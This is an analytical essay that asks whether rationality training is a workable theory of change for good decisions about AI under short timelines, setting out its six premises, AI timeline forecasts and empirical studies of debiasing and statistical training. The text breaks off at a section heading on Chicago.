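# Theories of change for high-stakes technology when time is short, and the evidence on rationality training

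## The claim that better reasoning is enough, and what it assumes

A theory of change lays out each causal step from an activity to a desired outcome, along with the assumption behind that step. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue about theories of change because they have limited money, perhaps little time, and very different ways to use both. Someone who expects the decisive choices about AI within a few years, and wants them to go well, could do technical research, work inside an AI company, press a government for laws, join a public campaign, or design better procedures for the people who decide. An older and less direct proposal is to make people better at reasoning in general and expect good decisions about AI to follow.

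That short version leaves out most of the theory, which depends on six premises on subjects ranging from the psychology of learning to the speed of AI research.

### Where the idea of a theory of change comes from

The term "theory of change" comes from programme evaluation, the branch of social science that checks whether public and charitable programmes work. Its first use is uncertain, according to the Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins*, but the American evaluation researcher Carol Weiss made it popular in 1995. She was writing about community anti-poverty programmes, which funders had supported since the early 1960s. Evaluators had measured the programmes' results, but the assumptions about how they would work had gone largely unexamined.

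In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss breaks down the idea that training disadvantaged young people will get them into work into fifteen steps. Young people have to hear about the training, sign up and keep attending. The trainers have to teach well. The trainees have to absorb the lessons and look for jobs, employers have to have jobs and offer them, and the new workers have to stay. Any of these steps can fail, and Weiss thinks this is why such programmes usually achieve so little. In the best cases, the employment rate is perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher among participants. People in policy circles considered one San Diego scheme a great success because about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had work after two years. Some of that difference had faded by the five-year mark.

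If each of fifteen independent steps has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all fifteen hold is about 21 percent.

Weiss also noticed that a programme is based on a diagnosis of the problem. Job training is based on the assumption that young people are out of work because they lack skills and good habits. If the real cause is a shortage of entry-level jobs, even excellent training will do little. For rationality training, the diagnosis is that people make bad choices about dangerous technology because they reason badly. A rival diagnosis is that they reason well enough, but competition or self-interest pushes them to the wrong choice.

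In *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, James Connell and Anne Kubisch give three criteria for a theory of change. It should be plausible, meaning that evidence and common sense suggest the activities would lead to the outcome; doable, meaning that the money, people and political room will be there; and testable, meaning that it is specific enough for an evaluator to track its progress. In their experience, people find it easy to agree on the final goal and fairly easy to name the first activities, but hard to work out the steps in between. The rationality proposal fits this pattern well. "Teach people to think" is a clear first activity and "good decisions about AI" is a clear enough goal, but most of the doubt is about how one would lead to the other.

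### Time, rationality, and broad and targeted work

Short timelines are the view that AI able to do most intellectual work, including AI research, is likely within a few years. The decision deadline is the point after which a contribution can no longer change a given outcome. It doesn't have to coincide with the arrival of any particular AI system. For example, a law about training such systems has to exist before the training starts, but a rule about their use in hospitals can come later. The lag of an activity is the time between starting it and its first effect on a decision that matters. A weeklong course for a sitting minister might have a lag of months, while a new school curriculum has a lag of decades.

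General rationality is skill, across subjects, at forming accurate beliefs and choosing actions that serve one's aims. Writers in this area call the first part "epistemic" and the second "instrumental". Both count here, since someone who judges a risk correctly but does nothing about it has only the first. Rationality training is teaching meant to raise general rationality, rather than skill in one subject or task. It overlaps with debiasing, which covers any attempt to reduce a known systematic error of judgement, whether by training people or by changing how decisions are set up. Transfer is the use of a trained skill on problems or in settings unlike those of the training. Without it, a course in general reasoning helps people only with problems and settings like those in the course.

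Rationality training is also a clear example of what the philosopher Nick Beckstead calls a broad approach. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguishes broad attempts to improve the future from targeted ones. Broad attempts, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee, while targeted attempts aim at something specific, such as stopping an asteroid. He treats the two as ends of a spectrum and says no one knows where on it the best opportunities lie. In a talk the same year, he described the choice as between preparing for specific pivotal challenges and raising humanity's capacity to deal with whatever challenges come.

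The case for broad work relies on historical comparisons. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who has read a novel containing a telephone and wants future people to have good long-distance communication. Trying to design a telephone would be hopeless. He would do better to teach, or to defend science against its political and religious enemies, and leave the telephone to later people who would know more. According to *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord replies that such comparisons may mislead. He argues that most of the present risk to humanity's survival comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so people can now work on specific risks, which they could not do in 1500. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work.

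Ord's reply seems stronger for AI. The telephone story works because centuries remain and better-informed people will take over the job. If the decisive choices come within a few years, the people who will make them are already adults, and most already hold their jobs or something close to them.

The same forum entry distinguishes the number of causal paths from an activity to its effect from the number of steps along each path. Handing out bed nets saves lives through one short path, while promoting peace lowers the risk of catastrophe through many long ones. Rationality training resembles promoting peace. When there are many paths, one can fail without blocking the others, but long paths take time, and most of them are too slow to meet a near deadline.

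### The proposal of 2009

The best-known version of the idea dates from March 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded the community blog LessWrong. According to the EA Forum, the blog's purpose was to improve "epistemic and instrumental rationality".

In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, a post from that month, Yudkowsky takes religion as his example of a widespread error and asks what a teacher could do about it without mentioning it. He imagines a course that covers only general methods of reasoning, with examples unrelated to religion, and asks how many students a survey would find had lost their faith five years later, compared with a control group. The waterline is the general level of sanity in a society. If it rises far enough, he argues, particular errors will disappear without anyone attacking them one by one.

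A reader who does not think religion is an error can substitute another belief without changing the design of the test. Yudkowsky described a controlled trial of transfer, with a long follow-up and a ban on teaching to the test. This is a demanding standard and a good one for judging the later evidence.

Yudkowsky thinks the basic material would fit into one undergraduate course with no prerequisites, but his post also includes examples that complicate this proposal. He points to two religious Nobel laureates, the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann. Aumann is the harder case because he proved well-known theorems about how rational people should respond to each other's beliefs. If Yudkowsky is right about religion, a person can master the theory of rational belief and still not apply it to their own beliefs. Yudkowsky answers that if all their colleagues had taken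 the course, the colleagues would have corrected the two men or thought too little of them for a Nobel Prize to follow. His proposal therefore relies on groups as well as individuals.

Yudkowsky's companion post, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, argues that many causes need supporters slightly more rational than average, because it takes some care to see their point. He names atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, and calls the AI organisation now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute an extreme case. After years of slow progress there, he had turned to creating rationalists instead. He argues that if every such cause also taught a little general rationality, each would lose some of the people it trained to other causes and gain some people trained by others. He concedes that a cause might recruit people trained by others without training any itself, but thinks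 the problem is manageable, since shared teaching materials could stop mentioning that cause.

This can lead to two different claims. The sufficiency claim is that raising general rationality would by itself secure good decisions in time. The marginal claim is that extra effort on rationality does at least as much good as the same effort elsewhere. Yudkowsky's posts assert neither. He expected people trained in rationality to go on to support particular causes, which would still have their own work to do, and he allowed that rationality "may not be the most important thing in the world". He also advised supporters to keep arguments about which cause deserves the next dollar to specialised forums, because he thought such arguments put people off giving. But someone choosing how to spend the next few years has to make that comparison.

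### The argument in six premises

The full argument runs as follows.

1. Teaching can raise people's general reasoning skill.
2. People who have the skill use it unprompted in real decisions.
3. The people who receive the training make the decisions that matter, or influence them.
4. Better reasoning by individuals produces better collective choices.
5. All of this happens before the decision deadline.
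6. Good decisions need nothing else. (In the marginal version: nothing else does more good per unit of effort.)

None of these assumptions is absurd. Two of them, that better reasoning can be taught and that people will use it unprompted, are ordinary psychological claims that experiments can test. They are distinct, because a student may do well in a probability exam and never think of probability when buying a house. Organisations have tried to teach reasoning skills that people will go on to use unprompted, and the best known of these is the Center for Applied Rationality.

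The premise about who receives the training leaves open whether to teach everybody or only the likely decision-makers. Teaching everybody would reach the decision-makers eventually, but most of the effort would go to people who will never take part in a decision about AI. Teaching only the few hundred people likely to take part requires far less effort per decision, but the teacher has to guess who they will be, and they have to want the lessons. Choosing this group also moves the proposal well away from the broad end of Beckstead's spectrum and towards the targeted end.

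Individual skill could improve collective choices if colleagues correct one another, as Yudkowsky pictures. But it could also fail to, since two company heads may each judge the danger accurately and still conclude that stopping alone would only give the other the lead.

For the sufficiency claim, failure at any step is fatal. The marginal claim is more forgiving, because its first five premises can hold to a degree. A rough way to write it is:

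benefit per unit of effort ≈ gain in skill × share of real decisions in which people use it × their weight in the decisions that matter × how far collective choices follow individual judgement × chance that it all comes in time

If any factor is near zero, the product will be too, however high the others are. Enormous stakes don't strengthen the case for training over technical research or legislation, because they multiply the benefits of all three. Defenders of the marginal claim should probably argue instead that training may improve those rival efforts. If its graduates go on to do sounder technical work or write better laws, training deserves some of the credit.

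### How far the forecasts differ

The premise about timing depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the fast end. Its latest update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 16, 2026), reports that their forecasts had become slightly shorter. They try to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, which they define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their original model used measurements by METR, a research organisation, of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. The August update adds estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up work. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an earlier fast forecast, predicted that artificial general intelligence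 (AGI) could arrive as soon as 2027. By AGI he meant AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as humans.

One of the slower forecasts comes from a survey cited in Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of automating complex knowledge work, such as AI research, by 2060, and of automating all labour only in the 2100s. Kannegieter mentions a concern that the people who chose to answer may have leaned towards early dates. But the answers are more than two years old, and the same researchers might well choose earlier dates today.

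The forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. A company could have its Automated Coder while AI still fell short of good lawyers and architects, so both forecasts might turn out right. Definitions can shift dates a long way even within one group of respondents. The surveyed researchers put at least four decades between automating work like their own and automating everyone's. The deadline for decisions could depend on either kind of milestone, but if automated coding makes AI research much faster, the choices that matter may come around the time of the earlier one.

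Kannegieter wrote to dispute Aschenbrenner's date, but his technical evidence has aged badly. He cited the ARC abstract puzzles, on which the best model scored 43 percent in July 2024, against a human average of 84. Later models have done far better. His argument about policy does not depend on those scores. With three years left, he says, researchers have no time to develop enough new safety methods, and governments can justify almost anything to win a race. With ten more years, technical work and trust between rival states have a chance to develop. Whether training people to reason can help depends at least as much on the date. A programme begun in 2026 that takes five years to affect anyone's decisions would miss a deadline in 2028 but have nearly three decades to spare before one in 2060.

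## Can general reasoning skill be taught?

Whether reasoning can be taught depends a good deal on what counts as having taught it. Suppose a teacher explains the law of large numbers, the rule that a large random sample is usually a better guide to a population than a small one. A student who can explain the rule at the end of the lesson has learned it. If she can still explain it three months later, she has retained it. If the lesson used opinion polls and she then applies the rule to a test question about car repairs, that is near transfer, because the subject is new but she is still taking a test and can probably guess what the examiner wants. It would be far transfer if, a year later, she were hiring an assistant and, without anyone mentioning statistics, discounted a candidate's impressive interview because an interview is a very small sample of someone's work.

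The rationality proposal depends on far transfer, which researchers have rarely measured. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) sets a strict standard for it. People must be observed behaving better in realistic conditions away from the training, without knowing they are being tested, and their own accounts of how they would behave don't count.

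### Gumballs and baseball

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) asked whether people reason with abstract rules or only with habits tied to particular subjects. If people have only such habits, there is no general skill for a course to improve, and teachers have to teach reasoning separately in each subject.

Their first experiment used 347 adults and high school students from suburban New Jersey. Some read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in which 70 percent were blue. The samples of 25 came closer to 70 percent, on average, than the samples of four or one. Others read three worked examples in which the law of large numbers settled an everyday question. Another group had both lessons in a session of about 25 minutes. Everyone then wrote answers to a set of problems. In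 one, a man plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better.

People with no training used some statistical idea in 42 percent of their answers. The figure was 56 percent after the lesson on the rule, 54 percent after the examples and 64 percent after both. It was 44 percent for another group that read only a one-sentence statement of the rule and a brief example, so a simple reminder can't explain the gain. Among answers that mentioned chance or sample size, the share that used the idea correctly rose from 54 percent without training to 71 percent after both the lesson and the examples.

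The examples all concerned objectively measurable things, such as success in sport, but the gain was just as large on problems about lotteries and personal impressions, such as which college a student would like better. A second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, varied the subject of the examples, and training again helped about as much on other subjects as on the one taught. This is good evidence of near transfer, but the test came straight after the lesson, in a booklet that told trained people the law might help. Fong and colleagues also chose problems that some untrained people already answer statistically, and they warn that brief training may not help with harder ones.

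Less encouragingly, people used statistics in 75 percent of answers when the problem had an obvious element of chance, but in only 33 percent when it was about personal impressions. When they did think statistically, their answers were about equally good on both kinds of problem, so their difficulty was in noticing that the rule applied. Training raised both percentages by similar amounts, so the gap remained.

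A third experiment showed the same difficulty by asking why a traveller who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when he goes back. Only 5 percent of students who had never taken statistics suggested that the first meal might have been a lucky draw. When the traveller had instead picked the dish by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, 50 percent did. Among scientists at a research laboratory, nearly all with doctorates and many statistics courses behind them, 80 percent suggested luck without the pencil. Fong and colleagues point out that the scientists may have been cleverer to begin with, but *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, also reports large effects from graduate training in psychology and medicine. That training takes years, though, in subjects where students handle uncertain evidence all the time.

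The fourth experiment comes closest to far transfer. An interviewer telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and said she was surveying students' opinions on sport. She asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical answer is that an exceptional year is partly luck, so the next one will probably be closer to the player's usual level. The share of students who used a statistical idea, well or badly, rose from 16 percent in the first week to 37 percent in the last. Among those answers, the share that were good rose from 12 to 38 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On a question about early-season batting averages, the share of statistical answers rose from 50 to 70 percent. The course made no difference on two other questions, and the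 researchers could not explain why.

No student suspected a test, which makes this better evidence than most of what came later. But the study had no comparison group that spent the term on another subject, and after a statistics course, 63 percent of students didn't think of chance when asked about the rookies. Students also had nothing at stake when they answered a stranger's question about baseball over the telephone. Choosing between real options is harder, particularly when the statistically sensible one is unwelcome.

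### Why warnings about bias fail

Most people already partly understand the law of large numbers. Debiasing often requires more, because a person has to distrust an answer that feels right.

Early attempts to train people out of biases had so little success that many researchers turned to changing incentives or the way choices are presented. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) lists four methods for such training, taken from a 1982 review by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff: telling people that a bias exists, telling them which way it pushes their judgement, giving them feedback on their own answers, and adding extended feedback with coaching and strategies for avoiding the error. The 2015 paper still called the evidence inconclusive on whether training improves decision-making in general, citing among others a 1991 paper by the psychologist Hal Arkes.

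A warning alone does little for several reasons. Biased judgements feel self-evident to the person making them, and people notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, so they can easily agree with a lecture on bias and apply it to their colleagues rather than themselves. Someone who accepts that the warning applies to them still doesn't know how large their error is, and may correct for it too little, too much or in the wrong way. The warning also helps only if the person recognises the situation when it comes up in an unfamiliar form, which the students struggled to do with the restaurant question.

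Experts also have difficulty applying their reasoning skills outside the tasks they practice. Morewedge and colleagues cite studies in which weather forecasters, who are very good at judging the chance of rain, were overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like patients, changed their preference between two treatments when the same figures appeared as death rates instead of survival rates. Philosophers with training in logic were as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as other academics. If years of professional practice carry over this poorly, an hour's lesson probably won't carry over well.

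One strategy, "consider the opposite", has done better. It involves asking people why their first judgement might be wrong, so unlike a warning, it gives them something to do. Korteling and colleagues note that it has reduced several different biases.

### An hour with a computer game

The experiments that revived interest in training received money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence services. To compare two kinds of training, Morewedge and colleagues gave each participant a single session of either a computer game lasting about an hour or a half-hour instructional video.

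The first experiment dealt with confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, and reading evidence that way), the fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by someone's character when the situation explains it) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers). In the video, actors committed these errors, and a narrator defined them and suggested ways to avoid them. The game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, made players commit the errors themselves as they searched for a vanished neighbour, tested hunches and judged people on thin evidence. At the end of each level, experts explained the biases, players estimated how biased they had been, and the game showed them how biased their choices were. Players then answered practice questions with immediate feedback. The game therefore used all of Fischhoff's procedures, while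 the video gave no feedback.

A second experiment used another game and another video on anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number or fact one sees), representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and projection (assuming others think and feel as one does). Participants in both experiments took tests before the training, right after it, and online 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

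| Training | Fall in bias at once | Fall in bias at follow-up | Effect size at once | Effect size at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% | 1.75 | 1.07 |

The effect sizes look huge, partly because of how the researchers seem to have calculated them. Where the paper gives enough detail to check, the effect size is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes. Studies that compare a trained group with an untrained one usually divide by the spread of people's scores instead. This often gives a smaller number, so the two kinds of effect size shouldn't be compared directly.

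A more serious problem is that everybody in these experiments had some training, so there was no untrained group to show how much people would have improved just from taking a similar test again. About a fifth of those who finished the laboratory session also did not complete the follow-up. The comparison between game and video is safer because people were assigned to one or the other at random. In the first experiment, the game did better overall, both immediately and after two months. In the second, its advantage was clear at first but only marginal after three months.

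People who watched the video were better at recognising and naming biases straight afterwards, scoring 69 out of 100 in the first experiment against 59 for the players, but the players gave fewer biased answers. Knowing about a bias and avoiding it seem to be partly separate skills, and the video mostly taught people about biases.

The game also produced some transfer. It covered three of the six forms of confirmation bias in the test, but players improved on the other three too, and the gain lasted at least two months. However, this transfer was only to other questions in the same kind of test. Confirmation bias also shrank less than the other errors in that experiment, with an effect size at follow-up of 0.58 for the game and 0.26 for the video.

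### Forecasting tournaments

A weakness of bias tests is that researchers write both the training and the test. Forecasting partly avoids this problem because world events determine the answers. The American intelligence agencies sponsored a series of tournaments over four years in which five university teams competed to put the most accurate probabilities on political and economic events. The Good Judgment Project won. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions.

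The organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, counting an outcome as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Take a question with two outcomes, such as whether a president will still be in office at the end of the year. A forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that he stays and 40 percent that he goes. If he stays, the score is

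(0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32

and if he goes, it is

(0.6 − 0)² + (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong one scores 2, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 60 percent can expect a score of 0.48 by saying so, but 0.66 by claiming to be 90 percent sure.

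*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training module for these forecasters. The module took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with a control group in each of the four years. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened in the past and to average multiple estimates (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some forecasters were instead trained to build scenarios, examining their assumptions and thinking through best and worst cases (Collins, *Better forecasting*).

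For the forecaster who said 60 percent and was right, an improvement of 6 to 11 percent would be like having said 61 or 62 percent. That is a small change on any single question, but it is worth having over hundreds of questions, particularly since the training takes less than an hour. Because the study had a control group, it is also firmer evidence than the games provide.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute the project's lead over the simple average of the crowd only partly to training. The other factors were work in teams and prediction markets, the selection of top forecasters, and better formulas for combining forecasts. Team members shared information and argued about their reasons. The formulas improved the group's answer without improving any member's judgement. Selection put the top 2 percent from the first year into elite teams, the "superforecasters".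 These people were already good forecasters, so their success mostly reflects selection and does not prove that good judgement can be taught.

The training does seem to have worked across a wide range of political and economic subjects. But the task was always the same, and people could easily recognise it because they were asked for a probability and knew it would be scored. The organisers also repeated the training every year, so the results don't show how long the effect of a single session lasts.

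### What the reviews found

Korteling and colleagues looked for every study of debiasing that either retested people at least two weeks after the training or tested for real transfer. They screened 52 articles and kept 12, which described 17 experiments. Eleven of the articles were about games or videos, and they overlapped heavily in the biases and methods they covered. Most found that the games still had an effect at the later test. In one experiment, a second round of play showed a benefit only after 12 weeks, so tests given on the day of the training can overstate or understate its lasting effect. Only one of the 12 articles tested transfer as the reviewers defined it, and it found some signs of transfer.

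The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training would help people much in real decisions. They also thought this fitted the theory that biases are "hard-wired" by evolution. The first conclusion is fair, but their review doesn't support the second. One study with a mildly positive result is very little evidence about whether far transfer is possible, and biases that were truly hard-wired shouldn't have shrunk for two or three months after an hour-long game. Their criteria also excluded research on broader improvements in performance, so the review doesn't show whether courses in statistics or training in forecasting work.

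*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* describes a much larger review, published in 2025. The title refers to a post in which Elon Musk said that schools should teach a list of 50 biases. The researchers screened 19,636 abstracts and analysed 54 randomised experiments with almost 11,000 students. Training modestly improved students' decisions. Games worked better than lectures, and teaching several biases together worked better than teaching them one at a time. Practice with good feedback worked well against overconfidence, which fits the results from the tournaments. Training hardly reduced confirmation bias; students could learn what it was and still look for evidence that they were right.

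This review should probably count for more than any single experiment because it pools many randomised trials. It also suggests that the effect sizes from the 2015 games are a poor guide to what most teachers could achieve. The researchers had no obvious motive to play the effects down, since they say that learning about biases transformed their own careers and they would like schools to teach the subject. *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland news item about the research, reported that training can "reverse" erroneous thinking, but the researchers' own word, "modest", is more accurate.

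Some educational psychologists doubt that general reasoning skill can be taught. EducationHQ's *National curriculum's omission of cognitive biases a surprising oversight* reports John Sweller's argument that no teaching method has been shown to produce critical thinking. He says that what looks like critical thinking comes from innate ability and extensive knowledge of the subject. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, disagrees and thinks schools can and should teach sound decision-making.

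Sweller's claim seems too strong. People who watched someone draw gumballs from an urn later reasoned better about choosing a college, though the lesson taught them nothing about colleges. But he is probably right that good reasoning depends heavily on knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows restaurants well knows that kitchens have good and bad nights, and so has reason to consider that one superb meal may have been luck. A general course can teach a rule without teaching the subject knowledge people need to recognize when it applies.

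### How long it lasts and how far it carries

The first premise of the rationality argument is true in a modest form. An hour or so of practice with personal feedback can reduce a handful of specific errors, and similar amounts of teaching can improve statistical reasoning and forecasting a little. In the game experiments, most of the gain remained after two or three months, but the researchers did not test anyone after a year, let alone after the five years that Yudkowsky proposed in 2009. The gains carry over to new subjects when people know they are facing a problem to solve. The evidence that they carry any further is thin, and much of it comes from students and volunteers. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2025), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, point out that management researchers have documented the harm biases do in organisations but paid less attention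 to remedies.

Reducing three or six specific errors is useful, but it doesn't show that a person has become a better thinker in general. Confirmation bias, the error that resists training most, is also a harmful one to keep. The head of an AI company who has decided that a new system is safe will get a stream of ambiguous test results, and confirmation bias will incline them to read those results as good news.

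The methods that work best also depend on quick feedback, which important decisions seldom provide. The 2025 review makes this point about careers, where people find out about 20 years too late whether they chose well. A government deciding whether to allow a dangerous technology may also get feedback late, or only once. Its officials would have to practise on something else, such as games or short-range forecasts, and then apply the skill to a very different decision.

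## Does training change decisions outside the laboratory?

The second premise of the rationality argument is that people who have a reasoning skill use it unprompted. For example, an official who practises on a game and later has to judge a real danger must apply the lesson without a reminder. Sceptics, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, had suggested that trained people correct their biases only when somebody raises the subject. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this premise on business students who did not know that anyone was watching for bias.

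### The racing case

HEC Paris, a business school, offered 318 graduate students a free session that it said could improve their "managerial decision-making ability". All but two volunteered. Each session was 80 to 100 minutes of *Missing*, the detective game that had reduced bias for at least two months in laboratory tests. Students chose from sessions spread over 20 days.

The same students had to solve a business case called Carter Racing in one of their ordinary classes. The case was not announced on the syllabus, different staff ran it, and nobody mentioned the game. Some students did the case after playing the game and others before, which gave the researchers a trained and an untrained group. After excluding 26 people who might have already seen the case, they had 182 trained and 108 untrained students.

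Each student plays the head of a motor-racing team who must decide, shortly before a race, whether to run or withdraw. Withdrawing has a large, certain cost, while running pays well unless the engine fails. One chart shows past engine failures at different temperatures and seems inconclusive on its own. A second chart, drawn to a different scale, shows the races in which the engine survived. Students have to compare the failures with the successes to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold of race day. Suppose, for illustration, that the engine had failed in three cold races and four warm ones. Temperature would seem to matter little until the students learned that the engine had also survived seventeen warm races and no cold ones. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on a cold morning in 1986.

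Among the untrained students, 72.2 percent chose to race, which was the inferior option. Among the trained, 58.8 percent did. The absolute fall is

72.2 − 58.8 = 13.4 percentage points

and the relative fall is

13.4 ÷ 72.2 ≈ 19 percent.

If the training caused the whole difference, it changed the decision of about one student in every seven or eight.

The article originally reported a relative fall of 29 percent, which does not follow from those two percentages. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's site now gives 19 percent, but the larger number still appears elsewhere, including in *Debiasing Your Decisions*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of the study for general readers. Even the corrected figure is imprecise. The odds of racing (the chance of racing divided by the chance of withdrawing) fell by 45 percent, with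 a 95 percent confidence interval of 8 to 67 percent.

The students were not randomly assigned to sessions, so more careful people may have signed up for earlier ones. Consistent with this, the trained group averaged 2.44 out of 3 on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, while the untrained group averaged 2.18. But students took the test after the case, so the game could also have caused the gap.

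Sellier and colleagues checked for self-selection in two ways. They adjusted for reflection scores, grades, work experience and other differences, and the effect remained. They then looked only at students who had played the game shortly before or after the case, since those students should be more alike. Among the 50 who played within a day of the case, half of the trained students chose to race, compared with 85.7 percent of the untrained. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, but 50 people is a small sample, and the researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance.

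It is also unclear what the students learned. The game teaches people to look for evidence against their hypothesis, but the written answers of students who had played it contained only slightly more reasons for withdrawing (1.23 on average against 1.08), a difference that could easily be chance. They also paid no more attention to temperature. They did give clearly fewer reasons for racing (1.45 against 2.07). The game may have taught them to test a hypothesis properly, or it may just have made them warier of a bold plan.

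In this case, better reasoning and greater caution would both lead to the right answer, which was to withdraw. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule out simple caution by showing that the trained students' lower confidence did not account for their choices. But people can be unsure of an answer without disliking risk, or dislike risk while being sure of their answer. A better check would be a second version of the case with the same story but with charts that favoured racing. Good reasoners would race in that version, while people who had only become more cautious would still withdraw.

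The effect may also fade. Of the students who had played up to 11 days earlier, 56.8 percent raced, compared with 63.2 percent of those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. The difference was not significant, but the second group had only 57 students, and the nine-point gap between it and the untrained students could also be due to chance. The study is good evidence that training can carry over to an unfamiliar problem without a reminder, which is more than most earlier experiments had shown, but the problem was still a classroom exercise in which no engine or driver was at risk.

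### Entrepreneurs who test their ideas

People who start companies make decisions with their own time and money. Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported a trial that began in Milan in 2016 with 116 Italian start-ups. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, added three more trials, with 250 firms in Milan, 132 in Turin and 261 in London. The four trials covered 759 firms, which the researchers randomly divided into two groups.

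The comparison was unusually strict because both groups attended the same number of sessions with the same instructors and learned to describe a business on a one-page chart, interview customers, run surveys and compare two versions of a product. The control group used these tools as it saw fit, while the trained group also learned to state a theory of why the business should work, derive predictions from it, and use the tools to test them. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the method of reasoning and not from extra business knowledge or attention.

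One participant in London, who sold consumer electronics, theorized that his customers knew little about technology and only wanted to solve a particular problem. If so, he should advertise solutions and leave out the technical details. He tested this with memory cards, presenting some as the solution for a specific device and others as ordinary products. The cards presented as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

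Research assistants telephoned the firms about every four weeks for up to 16 months, or nine months in London. About a third of all firms gave up their project in that time. The method raised the probability of giving up by 9.8 percentage points, and trained firms stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. They also earned about €7,000 more than the control firms.

The revenue result needs some caution. Many firms had no revenue, while one took in almost €1.5 million, enough to raise its group's average by about €3,900. The estimated gain was positive in all four trials, which is encouraging, but it was clearly distinguishable from chance only in Turin.

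The findings also changed as the sample grew. The 2020 paper reported that trained entrepreneurs were more likely to switch to a different idea and no more likely to drop out. In the combined sample, they were more likely to drop out and did not switch more often on average. Camuffo and colleagues now report that training makes firms more likely to change direction once but less likely to do so more than twice. That may be right, but it is a new claim that needs its own replication. There is stronger evidence for the increase in dropout, which appeared in all three later trials, though a little less clearly in Turin.

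To explain the pattern, the researchers describe an entrepreneur who gives the current idea a probability of success *p*, expects the next idea to have a probability *q*, and is willing to commit only to ideas above some threshold *t*. The entrepreneur then

- commits to the current idea if *p* > *t*;
- switches to the next one if *p* < *t* but *q* > *t*;
- gives up if both *p* and *q* are below *t*.

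Training could affect this choice in two ways. A good theory helps people find promising ideas sooner, which raises *p* for the early ones. Camuffo and colleagues call this efficient search. But people who have written down why an idea should work can also see how it might fail, so they may demand more before committing. This "methodic doubt" raises *t*. Someone whose current idea has a 40 percent chance of success and whose next has 35 percent would go ahead if her threshold were 30 percent but give up if it were 50 percent. Since trained firms gave up more often, the researchers infer that doubt had the stronger effect on that decision. They developed this explanation after seeing the results, so it is a reasonable hypothesis but not a confirmed one.

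Abandoning an idea is an improvement only if the idea was bad. Nobody can know what the abandoned ideas would have earned, but the trained group's higher revenue suggests that they abandoned little of value, at least within the first year or so.

A less-noticed result is the most useful evidence on the premise about unprompted use. During monthly calls, research assistants asked entrepreneurs open questions about recent decisions and scored the answers from 0 to 5 for signs that they were forming and testing theories. The entrepreneurs did not know about the scoring. Training raised the average score by 0.32, roughly a quarter of the usual spread between firms. So people did use the method unprompted, but only somewhat more than they would have without training. The calls may have kept the lessons fresh, though control firms received them too.

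### Young people and police officers in Chicago

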